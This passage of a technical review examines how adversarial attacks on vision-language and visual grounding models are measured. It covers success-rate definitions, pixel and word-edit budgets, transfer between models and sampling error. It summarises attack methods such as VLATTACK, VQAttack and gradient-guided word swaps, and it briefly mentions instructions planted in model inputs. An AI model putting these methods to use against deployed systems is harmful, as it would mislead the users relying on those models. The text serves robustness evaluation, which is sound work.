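The comparison also includes mean IoU, which can disagree with the attack success rate. One of the simpler attacks succeeded on 35.03% of RefCOCO+ phrases against the DMMI model, but mean IoU after the attack was only 16.55%. Even if every successful attack left an IoU of zero, the masks from attacks counted as failures would average only about 25%. Many of those masks must have been badly wrong, though some may have been wrong before the attack, since the comparison has no results for unaltered images.

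Models that operate a computer need a place to click, so *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) counts a prediction as correct if the click lands inside the right screen element, as do Ran and Zhao. If the model returns a box, the click goes to its centre. A box can therefore shift by up to half its width, instead of the third allowed on RefCOCO+, and a stretched box is correct as long as its centre stays on the element, even if it covers most of the screen.

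The table applies the three rules to a giraffe whose true box is 100 by 100 pixels. The last column uses box area in place of mask area.

| Output after an untargeted attack | IoU | IoU of 0.5 or less | Centre outside the true box | Area under 30% of the true area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box shifted sideways by 40 pixels | 0.43 | success | failure | failure |
| Box twice as wide, same centre | 0.50 | success | failure | failure |
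| Box half as wide and half as tall, same centre | 0.25 | success | failure | success |
| Box on a same-sized giraffe standing apart | 0 | success | success | failure |
| Box on a same-sized giraffe 30 pixels to the side | 0.54 | failure | failure | failure |
| Nothing usable | none | success | success | success |

For targeted attacks, Zhao and colleagues follow Gao and colleagues and aim at the top left corner, but their target covers 0.04% of the screen instead of 4%. Their attack succeeds if the prediction lands inside the target, whereas Gao and colleagues require a box that matches the target's size and position.

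Ran and Zhao aim at another element on the same screen, much as in the swapped-box attack. They attack only tasks that the model first got right, and they choose a random target that doesn't overlap the correct element. The base rate is therefore zero, because the model's click before the attack is never on the target.

The same design would work for boxes on RefCOCO+. A correct box has more than half of its area inside the true box, and a box that matches the target has more than half of its area inside the target. No box can do both if the true box and the target don't overlap. However, requiring such a target would make the test set smaller. Ran and Zhao found a suitable target for only 896 of their 1,272 tasks, and RefCOCO+ would lose the phrases whose objects overlap every other candidate in the image.

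## Attack success rate and its several definitions

After a script marks each answer or box right or wrong, researchers combine the marks into one number in different ways. Gao and colleagues' attack on the image representation lowered MiniGPT-v2's accuracy on the RefCOCO+ validation phrases from 76.22% to 21.86%. They report only those two accuracies. Another author could describe the same result as an attack success rate of 54% (the drop in percentage points), 71% (the drop as a share of the original accuracy) or 78% (the error rate under attack).

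### The quantities that share the name

Write c for clean accuracy and a for robust accuracy. Attack papers usually mean the share of initially correct inputs that become wrong:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{inputs right before the attack and wrong after it}}{\text{inputs right before the attack}}$$

Computing this rate requires the result for each input before and after the attack. With only the clean accuracy, c, and the accuracy under attack, a, a reader can calculate the fall in points, c − a, or the fall as a share of clean accuracy, (c − a)/c. Counting every wrong output after the attack as a success gives 1 − a, which includes mistakes the model was already making.

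A targeted attack needs different measures. The hit rate, h, is the share of inputs on which the model returns the attacker's chosen output, and the base rate, b, is the share on which it returns that output without the attack. Some of the hits would have happened anyway, so h − b is a more conservative estimate of the attack's success. The table applies all of these measures to Gao and colleagues' validation results, with their swapped-box attack as the targeted example.

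| Quantity | Formula | RefCOCO+ validation |
|---|---|---|
| Initially correct inputs that become wrong | ASR | at least 71.3% |
| Fall in accuracy | c − a | 54.4 points |
| Fall as a share of clean accuracy | (c − a)/c | 71.3% |
| All wrong outputs after the attack | 1 − a | 78.1% |
| Hit rate on the chosen box | h | 29.9% |
| Hit rate minus base rate | h − b | 19.3 points |

The choice between points and shares of clean accuracy can reverse which dataset appears more vulnerable. On the validation phrases of RefCOCO, the easier dataset, the same attack lowered accuracy from 84.96% to 29.58%. This drop of 55.4 points is slightly larger than the one on RefCOCO+, but at 65.2% of clean accuracy it is a clearly smaller share.

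The 19.3-point increase is a lower bound on the share of phrases that produced the attacker's box only under attack, because some of the 10.65% that produced it without an attack may have stopped doing so. If all of them stopped, the whole 29.9% was new.

A single attack can also have two success rates, one for causing any wrong output and one for causing the output the attacker chose. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for models that pick an option or give a score instead of writing text. On a set of scoring tasks about a robot arm, instructions planted in the input made one model's score wrong on 70.6% of samples but never produced the score the attacker wanted.

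A more ordinary confusion is between percentages and percentage points. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its attack succeeds on 94.3% of questions put to ViLT, against 78.05% for VLATTACK and 35.13% for Co-Attack. It describes this as 21 percent more than VLATTACK and 59 percent more than Co-Attack, but the first figure is a relative increase and the second is a difference in percentage points. The leads are 16 and 59 points, or 21% and 168% in relative terms. Claims that a defence cuts the success rate by some percentage need checking for the same confusion.

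### Inputs that were wrong before the attack

An attack may accidentally correct some of the model's mistakes. Let u be the share of initially wrong inputs on which this happens. The outputs that are right after the attack then come from two places. A share c of the inputs started out right, and 1 − ASR of those survived. The other 1 − c started out wrong, and a share u of those became right. Adding the two gives

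$$a=c\,(1-\mathrm{ASR})+(1-c)\,u$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac{c-a}{c}=\mathrm{ASR}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,u$$

The fall in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy equals the attack success rate if u, the share of initially wrong boxes that the attack corrects, is zero. Otherwise, it understates the rate. With clean accuracy c = 0.7622 and accuracy under attack a = 0.2186, the attack success rate would be 71.3% if u were zero and 74.4% if u were 10%. If initially wrong boxes were right after the attack as often as all the others, u would be 21.86% and the rate 78.1%.

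Gao and colleagues don't report u. It is probably small for their attack on the correct text, which pushes the model away from the correct box whether or not the model had predicted it. That attack lowered validation accuracy to 36.18%, a fall of 40 points, or 52.5% of clean accuracy. u is more likely to matter for the attack on the image representation, which doesn't use the correct box. If MiniGPT-v2 had picked the wrong one of two giraffes, perturbing the image representation could move the box to the correct one.

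An attack can accidentally correct more answers than it spoils. Lan and colleagues tested 17 models on 200 altered images, and the accuracy of one of them, GEV-26B, rose slightly. The lowest attack success rate they report for this set is 3.2%, for a different model, so GEV-26B must have lost some correct answers, which its accuracy doesn't show because it gained slightly more.

On yes/no questions, u can be very large. If an attack reverses every answer of a model that was right 85% of the time, as in the InstructBLIP example, the attack success rate is 100%, but accuracy falls by only 82% of its clean value.

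### Which inputs researchers attack

Many researchers avoid the problem by attacking only inputs that the model got right. Clean accuracy on such a sample is 100%, so robust accuracy is 1 − ASR, and all the untargeted measures in the table give the same value. But the choice of sample can distort comparisons between models.

For VLATTACK, Yin and colleagues drew 5,000 correctly predicted inputs from each validation set. For VQAttack, they chose 6,000 VQAv2 questions that all five target models answered correctly. Gao and colleagues report accuracy on the standard splits, without selecting inputs by whether the model answered them correctly.

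To see what each choice does, suppose a dataset has 100 questions. A weaker model answers only the 60 easy ones correctly, and a stronger model answers those and 30 hard ones correctly. For either model, the attack makes half of the correct answers to easy questions wrong, and nine tenths of the correct answers to hard ones. It never corrects a wrong answer.

| Measure | Weaker model | Stronger model |
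|---|---|---|
| ASR on the questions that this model got right | 50% | 63% |
| ASR on the questions that both models got right | 50% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy on all 100 questions | 30% | 33% |
| Fall in accuracy on all 100 questions | 30 points | 57 points |

When each model has its own sample, as in VLATTACK, the comparison tends to favour the weaker model, because its sample contains only easy questions. This assumes that attacks succeed more often on hard questions, which seems likely because a model is usually less confident in its answers to them. Neither paper by Yin and colleagues tests this assumption.

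A shared sample, as in VQAttack, puts the same questions to every model, which makes it the fairest way to compare their resistance. But it leaves out hard questions that only a stronger model can answer, so it doesn't measure how that model holds up on them. The weakest model also has a large influence on the sample. If Yin and colleagues had added a poor sixth model, the success rates for the other five would probably have fallen, even though those five hadn't changed. The 79.00% success rate for VQAttack on ViLT therefore depends partly on which other models were tested.

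Robust accuracy, computed over the whole dataset, is the accuracy a user would experience under attack. It favours models with high clean accuracy, which may score well only because they started with more correct answers. The drop in accuracy, measured in percentage points, favours less accurate models. A model with a clean accuracy of 40% can't lose more than 40 points, so it may look more robust than one that started at 90%.

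Comparing attacks on a single model is safer, provided that all the attacks are tested on the same inputs. The comparison by Ramesh Babu and colleagues doesn't seem to meet this condition. They attacked 1,000 questions that all of their target models had answered correctly, with a pixel budget of 8/255. But their figures for older attacks on ViLT and BLIP match, to the second decimal, those in the VLATTACK paper by Yin and colleagues, who used 5,000 questions and a budget of 16/255. Their figures for a third model, GIT, are the same as Yin and colleagues' figures for a different model, OFA.

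If Ramesh Babu and colleagues copied these numbers, as appears likely, 94.3% and 78.05% come from different questions and budgets. The smaller budget and the shared sample should both have made success harder for their own attack, so its lead could be real. But VLATTACK is allowed to change only one word of the question, while their attack has no fixed limit on the number of words. The published figures are not enough to determine which difference matters more.

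### One try or many

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Lan and colleagues define one rate for inputs and another for attempts. For each input i that the model first got right, let Kᵢ be the number of altered versions, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if version j makes the model wrong and 0 if it doesn't. With 𝒟 as the set of inputs,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{sample}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}}\max_{j}s_{ij}}{|\mathcal{D}|}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{cand}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_{j}s_{ij}}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}}K_i}$$

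The sample rate is the share of inputs with at least one version that fools the model. The candidate rate is the share of all versions that fool it. If an attacker makes four versions of each of two photographs and only one of the eight fools the model, the sample rate is 50% and the candidate rate is 12.5%.

With K independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

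$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 5% of the time would succeed on 64% of inputs if it had 20 independent tries. Real tries are seldom independent, because the same fragile inputs tend to fail repeatedly. Lan and colleagues tested five kinds of image damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. On the model StandardOne-8B, the success rates for the individual kinds ranged from 10.5% to 60.3%, and 70.4% of inputs failed under at least one of them. If failures under the five kinds had been independent, that figure would have been 88%.

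Extra tries also produce more false successes. When Lan and colleagues required that other language models could still find the right answer in the damaged image, the 70.4% success rate fell to 47.0%. Similarly, a judge that wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes would, over 20 tries with independent errors, credit a useless attack with a success on 64% of inputs.

The base rate should therefore be measured over as many tries as the attack gets. Lan and colleagues sent a model called Jev the same unaltered text requests eight times each. It rarely erred in most groups of tasks, but it made at least one wrong decision on 3 of 30 samples (10%) about security incidents. Of the text attacks they ran on those samples, one also scored 10.0% and two scored 3.3%, so these rates don't show that the attacks had any effect.

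VLATTACK's rate is a sample rate that allows many tries per sample, because the attack changes the image, then the question, then both, until the victim gives a wrong answer. The image stage takes one try, and the text stage takes one for each altered question. The combined stage uses up to 20 of those questions, starting with the ones closest in meaning to the original, and tries each twice, changing the image a little more between tries. With 20 altered questions, the victim may have to answer 1 + 20 + 40 = 61 times.

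Each image-only attack in Yin and colleagues' comparison makes one altered image, as does BSA, the image part of VLATTACK run alone. On RefCOCO+ with OFA as the victim, BSA succeeded on 46.44% of phrases, BERT-Attack (the text part) on 4.66%, and the full VLATTACK on 58.14%. Even if BSA and BERT-Attack never succeeded on the same phrase, together they would reach only 51.1%, so at least 7 points must have come from the paired stage. On VQAv2 with OFA, the same calculation gives about 15 points. With ViLT, it doesn't show whether the paired stage contributed, because the two parts add up to 82.44%, more than the full attack's 78.05%.

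Some of the gain from pairing may just come from having up to 40 more tries. Yin and colleagues partly checked this by pairing the altered questions with an image they didn't update. This did better than using the image and text attacks in turn, but worse than the full method. Updating the image therefore seems to help, although the full method also gets two answers per altered question instead of one.

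Unlike VLATTACK, VQAttack builds one final image-question pair without querying the victim model, then tries it once. Its 79.00% on ViLT is therefore a success rate per try, whereas VLATTACK's 78.05% counts a success if any of dozens of tries works. The percentages are similar, but VLATTACK needs many more queries to the victim model.

A candidate rate, the share of tries that succeed, would be misleading for an attack that stops once it succeeds. If VLATTACK fooled the victim model on one question at the first try and failed 61 times on another, its candidate rate would be one in 62, or 1.6%, even though it fooled the model on half of the questions. A better summary is the share of inputs on which the attack has succeeded after one try, after ten, and at the end. Readers could then find the figure that fits an attacker who can query the model only a limited number of times.

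### How large a difference a sample can show

Even with identical rules, two samples of questions will give slightly different rates. For a success rate p measured on n independent inputs, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The last column below gives the smallest gap between two rates near 50% for which the confidence interval of the difference excludes zero, when the rates are measured on separate samples of the same size.

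| Inputs | Rate of 50% | Rate of 80% | Rate of 95% | Gap needed near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±3.5 | ±1.9 | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.5 | ±1.4 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±1.1 | ±0.6 | 2.0 |

A true gap of that size would be missed about half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the true gap has to be about 9 points with 500 inputs, 6 with 1,000 and 3 with 5,000.

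With 5,000 inputs, most of VLATTACK's leads over other attacks are far too large to be explained by sampling error. Even its narrow lead over BSA on RefCOCO+ with UniTAB (93.40% to 90.96%) is 2.4 ± 1.1 points. Yin and colleagues also replaced PGD inside VLATTACK with two later variants. The three versions had success rates of 78.05%, 78.77% and 78.07% on ViLT, which are statistically indistinguishable if treated as separate samples.

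Running both attacks on the same inputs allows a more sensitive test, because inputs on which both succeed or both fail provide no evidence about which is better. Suppose that on 1,000 questions, attack A succeeds where B fails 60 times, and B succeeds where A fails 30 times. A's success rate is 3 points higher, with a paired interval of about ±1.9 points, so the lead is probably real. The same gap between separate samples of 1,000 could easily be chance. The paired calculation requires per-question results, which papers rarely print.

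Small subgroups are much less informative. On geometry questions, Lan and colleagues report that their optimised images fooled none of four models that they had not optimised against, but there were only 15 such questions, and each model had answered fewer than that correctly before the attack. An attack with a true success rate of 18% would fail on all 15 about one time in twenty.

RefCOCO+ phrases aren't independent either, because about three describe each object. If results for the same object have a correlation of 0.5, 5,000 phrases give as much information as 2,500 independent ones, and the ±1.4 in the table becomes ±2.0. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole photographs instead of single phrases when they compute the interval. None of these intervals accounts for bias in how the inputs were chosen, however large the sample.

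Some reported rates are impossible with the stated sample size. VLATTACK reports 78.05% on ViLT from 5,000 inputs, but a rate measured on 5,000 inputs must be a multiple of 0.02%. All the VQAv2 rates in the two main VQAttack tables are multiples of 0.02%, which fits 5,000 questions rather than the stated 6,000. One of them, 6.34%, is impossible with 6,000, since 380 successes would round to 6.33% and 381 to 6.35%. Ramesh Babu and colleagues report 80.43% on GIT from 1,000 questions, which could only give multiples of 0.1%. These discrepancies barely change the intervals, but they make it unclear which inputs the authors counted.

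### What a paper should report

Four counts would settle most of these ambiguities for an untargeted attack. For Gao and colleagues' validation phrases, the published percentages give only the totals:

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | not reported | not reported | about 8,200 |
| Wrong before | not reported | not reported | about 2,558 |
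| Total | about 2,352 | about 8,406 | 10,758 |

With the four missing numbers, a reader could calculate the attack success rate, both kinds of fall in accuracy and u. For a targeted attack, the same table should count outputs that match the attacker's target, so that the base rate appears in it. Alongside the counts, a paper should give at least:

- the rule for a wrong answer or box, and how the authors chose the inputs, including which models had to get them right;
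- how many of the victim's answers the attack may use per input, with the success rate after the first try as well as the last;
- the result of putting the unaltered input to the model equally often, if its output can vary;
- a 95% interval that treats phrases or questions about one photograph as a group.

Releasing the result for every input would be better still, and it would help readers catch mistakes. In the VQAttack paper, the VQAv2 success rates against VLMO-Large are identical for six of seven attacks whether the attacker starts from ViLT or from ALBEF. Because those are different models, one of the two rows is probably a copying error, but readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

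## What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could change and how much access the attacker had to the victim model. For example, the text part of VLATTACK, which could change only words, fooled ViLT on 17% of VQAv2 questions, while the attack by Ramesh Babu and colleagues, which could change both pixels and words, fooled it on 94%.

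### What a pixel budget leaves open

A budget of 8/255 limits how much each colour value can change, but the number of values depends on the model's input size. Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, attacked four models with PGD. They resized photographs to 384 by 384 pixels for three of the models and to 576 by 576 for VLE, whose default input size is larger. VLE's images have 995,328 colour values and the others have 442,368, so an attacker with the same budget can change 2.25 times as many values when attacking VLE.

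They also gave VLE larger budgets, 8/255 and 14/255, than the other three models, which got 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, the one budget used for all four, the image attack succeeded on 52.83% of questions for VLE, the lowest rate, and on 53% to 58% for the others. VLE looks the most vulnerable when each model is compared at its larger budget, because its rate at 14/255 is 68.06%.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on whether the attacker adds it before or after preprocessing. Most COCO photographs are larger than 384 by 384 pixels, so the model's software shrinks them. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels part of a perturbation added before this step but leaves one added afterwards intact. In a transfer attack, the victim model may resize the image again, and saving the file as a JPEG discards more fine detail. A paper should therefore state at which point the perturbation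 budget applies.

The budget doesn't set the number or size of the steps either. VLATTACK uses up to 40 steps of 0.01, or 2.55/255. A pixel value can reach the edge of a 4/255 budget in two steps and of a 16/255 budget in seven, and the remaining steps correct the direction of earlier ones. On ViLT, Yin and colleagues found that success rose sharply between 10 and 20 steps and peaked at 40, with no further gain at 80. The search method also affected success. On UniTAB's VQAv2 answers, their image attack succeeded 48.40% of the time with plain PGD, 50.38% with a variant that adds momentum, and 42.74% with one that randomly resizes the image at each step.

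In transfer attacks, extra steps can even make the attack less effective, because the perturbation overfits the model used to compute it. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) describes this overfitting in two common attacks on image classifiers and proposes shrinking the steps over time to prevent it.

A budget does guarantee a minimum of similarity to the original image. If no value changes by more than ε, the root-mean-square change can't exceed ε either. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of image fidelity, is then at least

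$$20\log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

That gives 36 decibels for a budget of 4/255, 30 for 8/255 and 24 for 16/255, where a higher number means a closer match. Visibility still varies within a budget, since speckle that disappears in grass may be obvious in a clear sky even though the ratio is the same. *The Power of Decaying Steps* therefore uses seven measures of visibility. In its experiments, larger steps within the same budget raised transfer success until it levelled off, and also improved five of the seven measures.

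### Replacing a word

Every pixel can change slightly without changing what a photograph shows. Words don't allow such small changes, so attackers need another way to keep the meaning the same. VLATTACK may replace only one word, and the new text must have a similarity of at least 0.95 to the old one. A program called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, u for the original and v for the altered text, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

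$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Texts that the encoder treats as identical score 1.

Yin and colleagues report that VQAv2 questions average 6.21 words and RefCOCO phrases average 3.57, so one word is about 16% of an average question or 28% of an average phrase.

The replacements come from BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context. A word that fits can still change the meaning, as "blue" does when it replaces "red" in "woman in red shirt". Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red shirt, a woman in a blue shirt and a man in a red shirt, and the grounding model finds the woman in red before the attack. The table shows, for each edit, what it would mean if the model then chose a different box.

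| Edited phrase | Whom it describes | What it means if the model's box moves |
|---|---|---|
| "lady in red shirt" | the same woman | a real failure |
| "woman in blue shirt" | the other woman | a correct answer, if the box is on her |
| "man in red shirt" | the man | a correct answer, if the box is on him |
| "woman in nice shirt" | either woman | nothing, if the box is on the other woman |

The script compares every box with the original woman's, so it counts all four as successes for the attacker. Only the edit to "lady" shows that the attack fooled the model. The same can happen on VQAv2. If "Is the woman's shirt red?" becomes "Is the woman's shirt blue?", the right answer changes from "yes" to "no", and a model that correctly answers "no" loses credit.

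A threshold of 0.95 should exclude many such edits, but the encoder scores the text without the image, so the score can't reflect that "small" picks out one of two children and "cute" doesn't. The human check of VLATTACK doesn't establish how often this happened, because the workers saw only the original questions.

The strict threshold probably also explains why changing only the text rarely succeeds on short phrases, since few one-word edits to a four-word phrase leave its meaning almost the same. The text attack fooled UniTAB on 6.40% of phrases in RefCOCO+ and 22.03% in RefCOCOg, whose phrases are longer.

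On RefCOCO it reached 13.68%, about twice the RefCOCO+ rate, even though the phrases in the two datasets are almost equally long. One possible reason is that RefCOCO allows location words. Replacing "left" with "right" would make even a model that works correctly choose another object, and the script would count that as a successful attack. Yin and colleagues don't break the results down by the kind of word replaced, so this is only a guess.

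Guan and colleagues used much looser limits. They allowed up to three changed words, required a similarity of at least 0.5, and filtered out antonyms. Five students, all native English speakers, compared 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions and scored them from 0 to 1. The average scores for the four models ranged from 0.42 to 0.60 for meaning and from 0.40 to 0.56 for grammar. Guan and colleagues conclude that people could hardly tell the altered questions from the originals, but scores near the middle of the scale suggest that many of the edits changed the meaning or produced poor English.

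### Removing words instead

Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction*, tried to keep the described object fixed by deleting properties from the phrase. Deletion has an advantage over replacement because the shorter phrase remains true of the original object. If "woman in red shirt" describes someone, "woman" does too. The tester then only has to check that the shorter phrase doesn't also fit another object in the image.

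Their method, PEELING, works as follows:

1. ChatGPT splits the phrase into an object and its properties, such as "bag", "blue" and "with a D logo".
2. The program builds shorter phrases from the object alone or with some of its properties, such as "blue bag".
3. A question-answering model looks at the image and answers three questions: how many such objects there are, whether there is more than one, and whether any of them is a reflection.
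4. The program keeps the phrase only if the answers are "one", "no" and "no".
5. It then rewords the phrase by translating it into German and back, replaces a word with a synonym, and adds a typing error. "Blue bag" becomes "blue hamdbag".

OFA's accuracy on RefCOCO+ fell from 84.4% on the original test phrases to 64.0% on the altered ones, a relative drop of 24.2%. Much of that drop came from the rewording and typing errors. Property removal alone caused a relative drop of 14.2%, to an accuracy of about 72%.

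Three people judged samples of the altered phrases and found that, on average across the three RefCOCO datasets, 92.1% still identified the right object. If the same share holds for RefCOCO+, and OFA failed on every faulty phrase, its accuracy on the valid phrases would be 69.5%. Faulty phrases could then explain only about a quarter of the drop in accuracy.

The baseline is a bigger uncertainty. PEELING works only on phrases with more properties than they need to identify the object, which made up 46.2% of the samples that Chang and colleagues inspected. They compare accuracy on the altered versions of these phrases with accuracy on the whole test set. If OFA was already less accurate on these phrases, the deletions did not cause all of the drop. Testing the same phrases before and after the deletion would remove this doubt.

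The question-answering model that checks the phrases is also a version of OFA, so it may miss a second blue bag in the same images where the grounding model misses it, and accept an ambiguous phrase. Unlike an attack, PEELING doesn't search for the deletion that most harms the model under test, so its results are a poor guide to the worst case.

### Levels of knowledge

An attacker may have the victim model's full weights, as in Guan and colleagues' white-box attack and Gao and colleagues' white-box attack on MiniGPT-v2.

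Many victim models are public models that a company has fine-tuned on its own data. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, but a perturbation computed on the public model, as in VLATTACK, often keeps much of its effect on the fine-tuned model. In a less favorable case, the attacker has only an unrelated model on which to compute the perturbation.

Queries to the victim model are a separate resource that lets the attacker discard failed attempts and keep trying. Some services also return a score for each possible answer, which helps the attacker more than the answer alone. BERT-Attack, for instance, normally uses these scores to decide which word to replace first. An attacker may also know about the victim's defences and use that knowledge to design an adaptive attack.

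| Attack on VQAv2 | Pixel budget | Words changed | Limit on meaning | Model used to compute the change | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLATTACK | 16/255 | 1 | similarity of 0.95 | the victim's pre-trained version | yes |
| VQAttack | 16/255 | no fixed limit | similarity of 0.95 | any pre-trained model | none |
| Guan and colleagues | 4/255 to 14/255 | up to 3 | similarity of 0.5 | the victim itself | unrestricted |
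| Ramesh Babu and colleagues | 8/255 | no fixed limit | a penalty for changed meaning | a substitute they trained | none |

No two rows match, so comparing the headline success rates of any two of these attacks mixes several differences at once.

An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, because they can also use perturbations computed on other models. But with a budget of 8/255 and three words, Guan and colleagues' attack fooled VisualBERT on 76.49% of questions when they computed it on VisualBERT and on 80.76% when they computed it on ViLT. The attack computed on VisualBERT was therefore not the strongest available, and 76.49% understates how vulnerable the model is.

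### How to read VLATTACK's numbers

VLATTACK starts with the image. It runs PGD on the pre-trained model, but it doesn't aim at a wrong answer, since a pre-trained model hasn't yet learned to answer questions. It tries to make the model's internal representation of the altered image as unlike the original as possible, by lowering the sum

$$\sum_{b}\sum_{j}\cos\left(f_{b,j}(x),\,f_{b,j}(x')\right)$$

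Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and f with labels b and j is the j-th vector that block b of the model produces. The sum covers every block, so the attack disturbs simple features in early blocks as well as abstract features in later ones.

The image stage takes 20 steps. If it fails, VLATTACK returns to the clean image and alters the question instead. If that also fails, it divides 20 more image steps among the pairs of altered image and altered question, so three candidate questions would get six steps each and 20 would get one each. VLATTACK queries the victim model throughout and stops at the first wrong answer.

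A success for the full attack may therefore involve an altered image, an altered question or both. Yin and colleagues report these rates on VQAv2:

| Victim | Image only | Text only | Full VLATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 65.20% | 17.24% | 78.05% |
| BLIP | 25.04% | 21.04% | 48.78% |

Changing the image works far better than changing the text on ViLT, but only slightly better on BLIP. This is mainly because the image attack is 40 points weaker on BLIP, while the text attack is 4 points stronger. The three older image attacks in the comparison also do much worse on BLIP, with SSP, for example, dropping from 50.36% to 11.84%. Image changes computed on the pre-trained BLIP seem to carry over poorly to the fine-tuned version.

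The two models seem to differ less in vulnerability once the image attack has failed. If the image-only figures are a fair guide to the first stage, 34.80% of the questions survived it on ViLT, and the later stages broke about 37% of these. On BLIP, 74.96% survived, and the later stages broke about 32% of these. The success rates of the separate attacks on BLIP add up to 46.08%, 2.7 points less than that of the full attack, so pairing helped.

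With the total fixed at 40 steps, VLATTACK succeeded most often on ViLT when its first stage had only five, and its success rate fell steadily as that stage grew longer. A shorter first stage leaves more questions for the text edits. Yin and colleagues chose 20 steps for the first stage, despite the lower success rate, to keep the altered questions more natural.

### Transfer between different models

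VQAttack also works when the attacker has access only to a model other than the victim. Each round changes the image in two ways. The first pushes the image's representation away from that of the original, much as VLATTACK does. The second uses the correct answer, which ChatGPT combines with the question into a statement such as "The woman's shirt is red". The attack then hides the word "red" and alters the image so that the pre-trained model can't fill the gap. Many pre-trained models have learned to fill gaps in sentences, so the attacker can use this task in place of question answering.

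VQAttack also updates the question every few rounds, for example every five when there are 20 rounds and three informative words. It may replace every informative word as long as the similarity stays above 0.95.

Yin and colleagues tested VQAttack on five models. In the table, each row is the model they used to compute the attack, and each column is the victim. When the two names match, they computed the attack on the victim's pre-trained version.

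| Computed on | ViLT | ALBEF | TCL | VLMO-Base | VLMO-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 79.00% | 30.36% | 27.96% | 25.72% | 25.98% |
| ALBEF | 21.60% | 75.16% | 61.32% | 42.32% | 25.98% |
| TCL | 21.80% | 58.42% | 76.46% | 47.48% | 30.46% |
| VLMO-Base | 18.70% | 48.06% | 43.62% | 75.04% | 30.82% |
| VLMO-Large | 13.08% | 37.48% | 32.96% | 33.78% | 61.60% |

The average is 73% when the attacker has the victim's pre-trained version and 34% when the attacker has one of the other four models. The questions, the victims and the attack are the same in both cases, so the difference directly measures how much having the pre-trained version helps the attacker.

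Which model looks safest also depends on what the attacker knows. ViLT is the easiest model to attack for someone who has its pre-trained version, with a success rate of 79.00%. It is the hardest for attackers who have only one of the other models, with an average success rate of 19%. ViLT's structure and pre-training differ greatly from those of the others, so perturbations made for other models may not work on it. Its low transfer rates show only that the other four models are poor substitutes for it.

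Attacks transfer about 60% of the time between ALBEF and TCL, which share a structure but differ in their pre-training. VLMO-Base and VLMO-Large also share a structure but differ in size, with 175 million and 562 million parameters. Attacks transfer between them only 31% to 34% of the time, so a shared structure alone doesn't ensure a high transfer rate.

### Do words matter more than pixels?

The two papers by Yin and colleagues suggest that text is the weaker target. Guan and colleagues conclude that text strongly influences these models, and more so LXMERT and VLE, the two that process image and words in separate streams. Their attack uses the victim model's gradients to find the image patches and words that most influence its answer, then changes them. Its success rates on 5,000 VQAv2 questions are given below for a smaller and a larger budget, 4/255 and 8/255 (8/255 and 14/255 for VLE).

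| Victim | Image, smaller budget | Image, larger budget | One word | Two words | Three words | Larger budget and three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 55.75% | 57.98% | 18.69% | 34.11% | 50.95% | 85.52% |
| VisualBERT | 52.93% | 53.42% | 28.41% | 32.74% | 37.68% | 76.49% |
| LXMERT | 52.42% | 55.50% | 33.93% | 48.69% | 59.45% | 84.14% |
| VLE | 52.83% | 68.06% | 26.54% | 51.03% | 66.49% | 88.27% |

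By changing one word, Guan and colleagues fooled ViLT on 18.69% of questions, close to the 17.24% for VLATTACK's text attack. The studies seem to disagree mainly because Guan and colleagues then allow two more words to be changed. Each extra word adds about 16 points on ViLT, while doubling the pixel budget adds 2. Three words are also nearly half of an average question, and their similarity threshold of 0.5 allows edits that VLATTACK would reject.

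Even with three words, the text attack beats the larger image attack only on LXMERT. The body of the paper attributes 80.50% to the text attack on VLE, but the results table gives that figure for the image and text attacks together. The table does support the claim about separate streams, since the three-word attack is most effective against LXMERT and VLE.

The case for attacking text is stronger on a second task, in which the model judges whether a sentence about the positions of objects is true. On two of the three models, changing three words succeeds more often than attacking the image with the larger budget. But editing such a sentence can easily make a true statement false, so some of these successes may be spurious.

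The yes/no questions of VQAv2 raise the same doubt. Under the combined attack, accuracy on them fell to between 23% and 40% for ViLT, VisualBERT and VLE, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the altered questions may simply have had the opposite answer. (LXMERT's printed figure of 3.82% is probably a misprint, because the model's overall accuracy of 12.60% is higher than the figure for any single type of question.)

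Attacking both inputs clearly works better than attacking one, but not much better than it would if the image and text attacks succeeded independently. In that case, the larger image budget and three words together would fool ViLT on 79% of questions, VisualBERT on 71%, LXMERT on 82% and VLE on 89%. The combined attack's actual success rate is 6 points higher than this on ViLT, 5 points higher on VisualBERT, 2 points higher on LXMERT and 1 point lower on VLE.

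Guan and colleagues also see no link between a model's size and its robustness. Four models are too few to settle this, because a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and these four differ in design as well as size. The two VLMO models are a better test of size because their designs are more alike. VQAttack fools the larger one less often when the attack is built on each model's own pre-trained version (61.60% against 75.04%) or on TCL (30.46% against 47.48%), and fools both about equally often when it is built on ViLT. This suggests that larger models are more robust, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

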